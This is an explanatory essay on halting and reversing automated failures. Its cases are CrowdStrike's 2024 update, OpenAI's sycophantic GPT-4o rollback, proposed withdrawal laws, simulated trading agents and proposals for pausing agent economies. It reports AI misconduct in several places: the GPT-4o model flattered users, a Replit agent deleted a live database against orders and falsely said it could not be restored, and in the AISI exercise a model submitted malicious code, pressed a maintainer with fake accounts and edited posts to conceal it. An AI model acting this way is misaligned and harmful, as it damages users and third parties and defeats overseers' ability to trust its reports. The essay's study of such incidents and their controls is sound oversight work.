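Red Eléctrica could not stop its grid without causing the blackout it wanted to prevent. Software companies are usually better placed. They can stop sending out a bad update at any moment because they control the servers, and they normally still have the last working version. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes in July 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took a few days to withdraw a faulty model in April 2025.

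### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early in each boot to catch malicious software that also starts early. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, first internally and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small configuration files listing patterns of suspicious behaviour. These went to everyone at once so that Falcon could keep up with attackers.

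The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of Falcon gained the ability to check how Windows programs pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition file for these checks listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every pattern CrowdStrike had written so far accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there. CrowdStrike released four such patterns in March and April, and they worked.

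On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file with a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks files before release relied on the same wrong definition, so it passed the file. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory, treated that as an address, and tried to read from a location that did not exist. This made Windows shut down.

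Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Thousands of flights were cancelled despite this small share because many of the computers belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other large organisations.

The outage came from an ordinary programming mistake, not an AI failure. Falcon does include AI models, but CrowdStrike keeps the pattern files separate from them. The mistake did the damage because an automated system delivered it to millions of machines at once. CrowdStrike would have been far safer if its file had reached only a few machines. Partial delivery was the problem at Knight Capital, which would have been safe if its new code had reached all eight of its servers.

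### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. This worked well as a halt, since no other company had to agree and computers that were offline during those 78 minutes never received the file. CrowdStrike could also measure the damage simply, because a crashed computer stops reporting. It could compare the number of computers online with the number a week earlier, two figures that normally differ by about 1%. By 29 July the count was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

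But withdrawing the file only changed what CrowdStrike's servers sent out afterward. A crashed computer already had the bad copy on its disk. When it restarted, Falcon loaded, read the file and crashed the computer again, often before it could connect to the internet and fetch the corrected version. Some machines did connect in time. Stanford University's *CrowdStrike Outage* advised staff that a computer with a reliable connection, preferably a wired one, might recover after a few restarts.

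For the rest, someone had to repair each computer by hand, following the steps in Microsoft's *KB5042421*. A technician held down the power button, restarted the computer into a recovery menu and chose safe mode, which loads only essential software. If the organisation had encrypted the disk, the technician might also need that machine's recovery key. The technician then deleted the bad file and restarted. Microsoft later released a USB tool that automated part of this.

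Each repair was short, but the total labour was large. If a repair took 15 minutes, an organisation with 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians would need 50 hours from each technician, which is more than a normal working week. At the same rate, repairing all 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the true total was probably lower because some machines recovered after restarts.

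Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals by scanning their internet-facing systems. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. In one set of scans, 58% of the hospital services were back within six hours, and 8% took more than two days. In the other set, the median outage was 5.1 hours, about four times as long as the faulty file was available.

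These scans check hospital systems from outside, so they may count a system as down when staff could still use it on site. They also can't establish that CrowdStrike caused any particular outage. But one set of scans detected 128 failures that day, compared with about six on a normal day, so ordinary faults can account for very few of them.

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to send pattern files out in stages, waiting after each one to see whether anything went wrong. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the drop in the number of computers reporting in would have been a reason to stop. A customer who gets a pattern an hour later is unprotected against that attack for an hour, but the delay would have mattered little in this case because the file was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike also gave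 customers more control over when and where they install these files.

### A model that agreed too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

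The cause was probably a change in how OpenAI trained the model. In the last stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total score is

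score = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user feedback

If w is 0.8, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If w falls to 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Neither signal has changed its view of either answer, and only the weighting is different. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's training uses many more signals.)

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems.

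The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
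| Monday 28 April | Started restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished, about 24 hours later |

Changing the standing instructions, the text that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, quickly fixed part of the problem. Restoring the old model took a day because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults as it moved users back. That caution was reasonable, given what happened when Knight Capital hurriedly restored its old code.

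These details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in making the mistake look honest. But the account includes facts that embarrass the company. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but in *2nd May 2025* he compared the longer one to a good postmortem on an outage. Neither he nor OpenAI gives a figure for how much more often the new version flattered people.

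### Why nobody could set a threshold

Anyone who sees a $40 share sell for a cent can tell that the price is wrong. A single flattering answer from ChatGPT is much harder to judge, because a business plan that it calls strong may in fact be strong.

Flattery shows up as a pattern across many answers. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same 1,000 bad business plans and counted how many each one praised. If the old version praised 200 and the new one 600, something had plainly gone wrong. But a rise to 250 might be a fault or just a friendlier tone that most people would welcome. OpenAI could compare the new version with the previous one, but it had no scale for measuring the difference and no agreed limit on it.

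User approval was the closest thing to a public measure, and it was misleading because people often like being flattered. Market prices have a safeguard against this kind of error because someone who pays too much for a share loses money, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice loses nothing at that moment.

Before the rollback, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat problems with the model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if they couldn't be measured precisely or users liked the model. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial stage for volunteers.

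The lack of a threshold was most harmful before the release. OpenAI did not need one to withdraw the model afterwards. It decided on Sunday that the model fell short of its expectations and withdrew it, much as Matthew Chamberlain of the London Metal Exchange decided that the nickel price no longer made sense. Elliott lost money when Chamberlain cancelled its trades, but no one had a contractual right to the model's flattering answers, so OpenAI could act on its judgement with little harm to anyone.

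### Advice cannot be rolled back

OpenAI had restored the previous model for every user by Tuesday, but someone who asked on Saturday whether to stop taking a medicine or leave a marriage might have acted on the answer by Monday. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

OpenAI had also not announced the update properly, because it expected the change to seem subtle, so users had little reason to treat that weekend's answers differently from the previous week's.

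OpenAI could perhaps have added a warning to the conversations from those days, but it does not mention doing so in its account. A warning might have reached some people before they acted on the advice, but it could not have helped those who already had. Compensation would have been even harder, because nobody can calculate what a person would have done after a more honest answer. Binance, by contrast, could compare the price at which it had liquidated a customer's coins with the price elsewhere.

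### Published weights

OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o because the model was hosted, meaning that it ran on servers OpenAI controlled. Other developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how a model answers. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model, change it and pass it on.

Paul Roetzer, founder of the training and media company Marketing AI Institute, said of the ChatGPT case, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back". He is right about copies people have already downloaded. The developer can take down the download page and publish a better version, but each person with the old one decides whether to stop using it.

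A Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During the twelve days before that, it could have withdrawn the model by switching off its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded since, even if it decides that 81% was too high.

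Publishing weights is therefore rather like settling a trade, and a developer that waits a few weeks after the hosted release before publishing them has time to find faults. Twelve days would have been enough to notice the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which OpenAI recognised on the fourth day, but probably not to learn what skilled criminals can do with a model.

Published weights also have an advantage in accidents like these two. Downloaded copies do not update themselves, so a developer's bad update reaches only the people who choose to install it. A company running its own copy of a model in April 2025 would have had the same model on Monday as on Thursday. OpenAI controlled its model centrally, which let it release the update everywhere within two days and withdraw it everywhere within a day.

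### Who else can order a withdrawal

CrowdStrike and OpenAI both withdrew their updates voluntarily. A legal power matters when a supplier refuses, or doesn't believe there is a problem.

The European Union has such a power for general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4o, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission request that a company restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has more power than the word "request" suggests. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that it can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with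 a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for how dangerous a model must be before the Commission can act. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU to demand safety measures based on its own tests, but the Act does not set that condition for withdrawal. The Commission therefore has wide discretion, somewhat like the London Metal Exchange.

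The European Commission intends to start with technical discussions with companies, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and would use its formal powers when those are not enough. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of going further. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

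Christoph thinks these are among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over advanced AI. He also sees an advantage in having one enforcer, because 27 national authorities enforce the EU's privacy law and have done so unevenly. His main worry is staffing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 by 2030. According to Tech Policy Press, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had met a recent AI intrusion with "silence".

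Staff numbers matter because the Commission would need to understand a fault before it could demand a remedy. It had no power to demand one for AI models in April 2025, but if it had, OpenAI would almost certainly have completed its rollback before the Commission got through its first round of questions. The power is better suited to a model that stays dangerous for months. It is also less effective for models with published weights, because a developer that agrees to a recall can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

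### The American draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft US bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would allow a withdrawal only in much narrower circumstances than the EU's law does.

| | EU AI Act, in force | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | A federal judge |
| Test | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
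| Causes covered | Not limited to a list | Biological weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks |
| Usual first step | Discussions with the company | Report by an independent evaluator |

The details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), except for the judge's role, which comes from BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test companies' models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

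The argument for a high bar is that officials could abuse a power to block models by using it against a company they disliked, or by responding to a vague fear by shutting down a service that millions of people rely on. A judge and a threshold fixed beforehand make that harder. Anthropic based the draft on its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends legal authority to block dangerous models and rules that prevent government overreach. Anthropic called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that congressional staff had asked what the proposal would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law.

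This law would cover Anthropic, and safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill may make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could block stronger laws later. He prefers the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that bill would greatly expand the independent audits that Illinois lawmakers had just approved for large developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft for Congress need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but objects to Anthropic starting from such weak terms.

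Anthropic's earlier text also gives the critics some support. Quartz (2026) lists four risks in the June proposal, and the fourth, AI that speeds up AI development, is not among the three causes reported in the draft.

Advocates also objected that evaluators would not need a licence and that the bill would override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. That revision would not change the test for blocking a model.

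The test resembles the exchanges' rules for cancelling trades because both fix a number in advance. But when FINRA cancels a trade, the price is already on the public record. A judge would have to decide whether a model was about to cause $1 billion in damage, and the company's lawyers could dispute every estimate. The threshold would stop officials from acting on small risks, but the two sides would still have no agreed way to measure a large one.

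The draft would not have covered either the 2024 or the 2025 withdrawal. The CrowdStrike crash very probably cost more than $1 billion, since that works out to only about $118 for each of the 8.5 million affected computers, but it did not come from an AI model and nobody foresaw it. The harm from ChatGPT's flattery was spread across millions of private conversations, and flattery is not on the list of causes.

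Requiring an *imminent* risk works worst for models with published weights. With a hosted model, a judge could wait for strong evidence and then order the company to switch it off. Once the weights are public, an order can stop the company from distributing them, but the people who could cause the damage may already have a copy. To prevent this, a court would have to act before publication, when the risk would be hardest to prove.

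## AI agents that act across many organisations

A company can withdraw a hosted model within a day. But if the model has been working as an AI agent, withdrawing it does not undo what it has already done in other organisations' systems, such as placing an order with a merchant, sending a message to a stranger or changing a shared program. Stopping many agents at once ought to be easiest inside a share market, which already has halts, public prices and rules for cancelling trades.

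### False headlines in a simulated market

Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, reported that AI agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. None of the designs includes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to finish an answer, which takes about four minutes in one popular design. Seven designs come with code, but none of that code enforces a limit on losses or holdings outside the model.

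To measure the harm those gaps could do, Wang and Saxena gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 300 shares and a snapshot of the market, and asked each for a single order to buy, sell or hold. Some snapshots included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

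The models also sold in response to real hoaxes. All three did so every time with the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex within 16 minutes in 2000. Luna did better on a 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, holding its shares in 318 of 324 cases and usually replying that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold only 28% of the time on the tweet, but 96% of the time when Wang and Saxena changed "Barack Obama" to "the President". It had apparently recognised a famous hoax, which would not protect it against a new one.

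They then put hundreds of simulated agents, each choosing as one of the models had, into a market for a single share worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes. Other traders know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down until those buyers absorb shares as fast as they arrive:

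fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

An order to sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 shares a second, for which the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation gave 2.6%. If 400 agents all act on the false headline, they sell the same total in four minutes, or 500 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated price fell by about 9.6% at its lowest point, probably because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and because each sale moves the price more when trading is volatile.

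Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of 5% or more. Over 50 runs at each size, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. In a typical run the price recovered within minutes, but the investors whose agents had sold still lost money. Someone who sold the share short before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any agents.

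The agents could also do damage without a false headline. DeepSeek often sold when the price had dropped sharply and its position was losing money. In a simulated crash the size of the 2010 one, the price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna agents did not react to price changes alone, so they made no difference to that crash.

### What each control changed

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that the published designs lacked. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes once the price drops by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. The second caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. They also tested US-style price bands with a five-minute pause. The table shows the deepest average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

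| | False headline | 120,000-share sell order | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and holding limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US price bands and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Checking a second source completely solved the headline problem but didn't help with the other two. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, perhaps because a second outlet had copied the first, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

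The US pause never started in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The selling took about four minutes and the price band follows a five-minute average, so the band's lower limit fell with the price, which never stayed at that limit for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause. In the crash the size of 2010's, the pause started about twice per run and cut the extra fall caused by the agents from 8.1 percentage points to 3.7. The real bands move in steps and average over trades rather than time, so they might trigger a pause a little sooner or later than the simulated ones.

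The order freeze worked in all three cases, although nobody was in charge of all the agents. They stopped together because each agent's rule used the same public price. Every agent in the experiment had the rule, but in a real market someone would have to require it. Another drawback is that the agents' own trades sometimes set off the freeze on quiet days. It stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times per calm hour on average, and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

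An agent that reached its loss limit kept its shares and stopped trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with an ordinary stop-loss order, which sells at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, the chain reaction that regulators' staff suspected in 2010.

The simulation somewhat favours halts, because the share is worth $100 by assumption and the buyers know it, so an agent that waits is always right to wait. Wang and Saxena also tested a case where the true value falls by 8%. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, while with the order freeze and loss limits the price ended within 0.1% of it. But the buyers knew the new value in that case too, whereas nobody knew the true value in the nickel market of 2022.

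The crashes also depend on agents acting at about the same time. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. Crashing a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's total, but they would all have to hold shares in the same company and follow the same model.

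### A deleted database

Outside markets, the recorded incidents are smaller. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He wrote in public posts that the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried and it worked.

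No control stopped the deletion. Lemkin discovered it afterwards and could reverse it because the service kept saved copies. The agent's false report was nearly as harmful as the deletion, since a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones so that an agent working on one could not damage the other.

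A restore of this kind returns the data to the last saved copy. If a shop's database is saved at 9:00 and an agent deletes it at 11:00, the owner gets back everything up to 9:00 and has to re-enter later orders from emails or payment records. That is tedious, but the owner doesn't need anyone's consent, because no other party bought the deleted data or stands to lose when it comes back. For the same reason, nobody had to agree on a test for what counts as a clearly erroneous deletion.

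### Malicious code in a stranger's project

The second incident affected people with no connection to the agent's operator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026.

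Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same count for Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to real people. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

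The maintainer's refusal of the code protected the project's users. Separately, AISI's security team received an alert on 28 July about unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. This stopped all the agents, because AISI operated all of them. But some had been acting on the live internet for up to three days, and the alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

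Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. Later agents found and followed instructions that one agent had left there for reusing its accounts. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, worked with AISI to remove the material, and helped notify the users involved. GitHub's terms served as the agreed test for what counted as an error, and its control of the site made the removal possible.

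GitHub had no such power over messages the agents sent through a separate file-transfer service. AISI contacted other affected parties but does not report recalling those messages, and the time people had spent dealing with them was lost. AISI says some actions had a limited real-world effect, though its investigation found no resulting harm.

Establishing what had happened was also much harder than it is after a bad trade. A share trade goes into a public record that neither side can rewrite, but here the agent had changed its own posts. AISI, unlike the maintainer, had the agents' transcripts, and it identified 19 unsanctioned actions after its staff spent days going through them with scanning software and by hand.

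The agent's own view of its actions would have been a poor basis for stopping it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

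### Pausing an economy of agents

Lemkin and AISI could each switch off the agents involved because a single customer or institute was running them. When thousands of companies' agents deal with one another, no single organisation runs them all.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that groups of ordinary agents could together develop abilities that no single agent has. They propose having agents trade services inside a controlled market with a built-in off switch and monitored gates to the internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Each agent would need a registered identity tied to a legal owner. Software would check for danger signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing power, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

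Tomašev and colleagues propose a response in steps. The mildest would slow particular agents or parts of the market by charging more per transaction or limiting requests. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Staff would then classify the problem and, if necessary, contain it before full operation resumed. A paused US share, by contrast, reopens through a routine auction, whether or not anyone understands why it fell. If an agent market failed because of the sort of unfamiliar interaction that Perrow described, classifying the problem could take days, and by then the operator would be under heavy pressure to reopen. Tomašev and colleagues also don't define "non-essential", and an agent ordering hospital supplies might look much like one buying advertising.

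They give no numerical triggers and want the real ones kept secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Market regulators, by contrast, publish the thresholds for their halts. Secrecy makes some sense for a halt, and it would also weaken the magnet effect, because nobody can rush to sell ahead of a threshold they don't know. It would be a bad policy for reversals, since the main complaint about 2010 was that traders learned only afterwards which trades would stand. An operator could reasonably keep the threshold for a pause secret while publishing the threshold for voiding a deal.

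The gates are a harder problem, as the proposal acknowledges. The operator can stop all activity inside the market, and in principle it can also reverse entries in its own records. But the market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, for example by paying a supplier or sending an email, and the operator can't undo these actions once they pass through a gate. Tomašev and colleagues propose that people check outgoing actions, but concede that a large volume could overwhelm the checkers.

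*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, sorts agents by who governs them. A company can control its own agents directly. On a shared platform, such as an online marketplace, the participants can agree on common rules. On the open internet, there may be no common rules.

For shared platforms, they recommend delays between an agent's decision and its effect. Suppose 50,000 households use agents to find the cheapest electricity, and one supplier cuts its price by 1%. If all the agents switch within a minute, the supplier may not be able to serve them and will raise its price, which sends them all to the next supplier. A one-day delay would give the supplier time to see the orders coming and close the offer. (The numbers are invented, but Reid and colleagues describe this kind of cycle.)

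Delaying everyone by the same amount postpones the rush without spreading it out. The trading experiment suggests that variation helps more, since giving 400 agents different decision cycles cut the crash rate from 100% to 13%. A platform could delay each order by a random 1 to 24 hours. That would suit electricity contracts, but an agent buying a train ticket could hardly wait that long.

Reid and colleagues also propose that platforms monitor the whole population of agents and pause or slow them when too many act alike. No single company can monitor the whole population because it sees only its own agents. Reid and colleagues, too, give no numerical threshold for intervening.

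Nobody can yet halt or reverse a flash event among AI agents on the open internet. If a faulty tool spreads through several registries from which agents download software, each registry can remove its own copy, but no one can halt all the registries. No standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt. It also isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other people's business, whereas the London Metal Exchange had legal protection when it cancelled the nickel trades.

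An operator would also need to know who owns the agents it stops. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million accounts, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 human owners. One person can legitimately run many agents, but blocking a harmful account achieves little if its owner can open another.

### Undoing what agents did

Most proposals for reversal would restore the gap that markets already have between agreeing a deal and completing it. Reid and colleagues call this a clearance period. In their example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began, several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. With a clearance period, the company could cancel before the seller shipped anything. Reid and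 colleagues warn that this kind of reversal works only at human speed, because it relies on people spotting the mistake after the fact.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for a general reversal service. The plan includes a standard way for agents' users to request a reversal, and systems to carry it out. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, so part of the work would be to make these services easier to reach and able to handle more requests. If agents spread a malicious message that hijacks other agents, the messaging service's administrators could withdraw it from every inbox.

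Two users could also agree on grounds for reversal before their agents begin to deal. For example, a payment would be returned if an independent third party found that one agent had tricked the other into ignoring its instructions. Like the rules on clearly erroneous trades, this agreement would set the test and name the judge in advance. But FINRA can compare a trade with the last sale, whereas the third party would have to read a conversation and decide whether a persuasive sales pitch had become manipulation.

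Merchants would have good reason to resist letting customers' agents undo orders, because unpredictable rates of reversal would leave them not knowing how much stock to buy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites credit cards as a precedent, because US law gives cardholders the right to dispute fraudulent charges even if merchants object.

Easy reversal may also make people careless. In an invented example, a company's agents make 1,000 purchases of $50 a month, and 2% of them are mistakes, which costs $1,000. Closer checking would cost $200 a month and halve the mistakes, saving $500, so it would be worthwhile. If a rollback service reverses every mistake free of charge, the company saves nothing by checking, and the shops and the service bear the cost of the mistakes. If the service covers only half of each loss, checking saves the company $250 and is worthwhile again. Chan and colleagues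 suggest this sort of arrangement, in which users pay insurance premiums or bear a fixed share of each loss.

Some actions can't be reversed. An agent that controls a robot might injure someone, and Reid and colleagues give the example of confidential data that has reached another organisation. For these cases, Chan and colleagues propose preventing the action or paying compensation. Tomašev and colleagues propose funding compensation with a bond that an agent must deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. A harmed party could receive the bond if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. After the October 2025 crash, Binance had to decide whether to pay its customers and how much, whereas a bond would settle in advance where the money came from. But the bond also caps the payment, and an agent can cause far more harm than the bond covers.

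| Proposal | Who would run it | What number would trigger it | Who would define an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order freeze for trading agents | Brokers or the agents' owners | A price fall of three times the normal variation in a minute | Nobody, since it voids no trades |
| Tiered pauses in a controlled market | The market's operator, with independent overseers | None given, and the agents would not know it | The overseers |
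| Delays and monitoring on a platform | The platform | None given | The platform's contract and named arbitrators |
| Rollback service | Banks, websites and messaging services | None, because a user makes a request | The service, or a third party that both sides chose |

Only the proposal from inside a market comes with a number.

### How far trading controls carry over

Phil Venables, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs and at Google Cloud, argues that trading controls carry over to AI agents. The analogy is natural because trading firms have spent decades supervising software that acts faster than any person can follow.

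Wang and Saxena provide some evidence for this view. US and European rules already require order limits and kill switches for other trading software, and none of the 15 agent designs fully meets that standard. Wang and Saxena also restate the missing controls in general terms that don't refer to price. An agent needs an interrupt that doesn't wait for the model, and hard limits that the model can't change. Hospital ordering systems already use such limits to block doses outside a safe range.

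A rule that no agent may delete live data without a person's confirmation would have saved Lemkin's database. Blocking all but a few approved internet addresses would have kept AISI's agents away from the software project, and AISI has since begun adding such controls to its hacking exercises. Neither rule needs a common measure of error or another organisation's consent. However, tight limits make any agent less useful, and AISI had allowed open access to test the models under realistic conditions.

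The controls are also often missing in practice. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models. Other companies are unlikely to be ahead of banks, which have experience of trading rules.

The analogy is weaker for agents with different owners. A broker's limits work partly because the exchange can also halt trading, the clearing house checks every member, and everyone gets the same prices. Wang and Saxena's comparison of seven fields suggests that equivalent protections are uneven elsewhere. Payment companies check every payment for fraud, whether a person or an agent makes it, so an attacker who fools the agent still faces a control that can't be persuaded. In medicine and law, a pharmacist or a lawyer has to approve the result, which helps as long as they really check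 it. Agents that write software or trade cryptocurrency often have neither protection.

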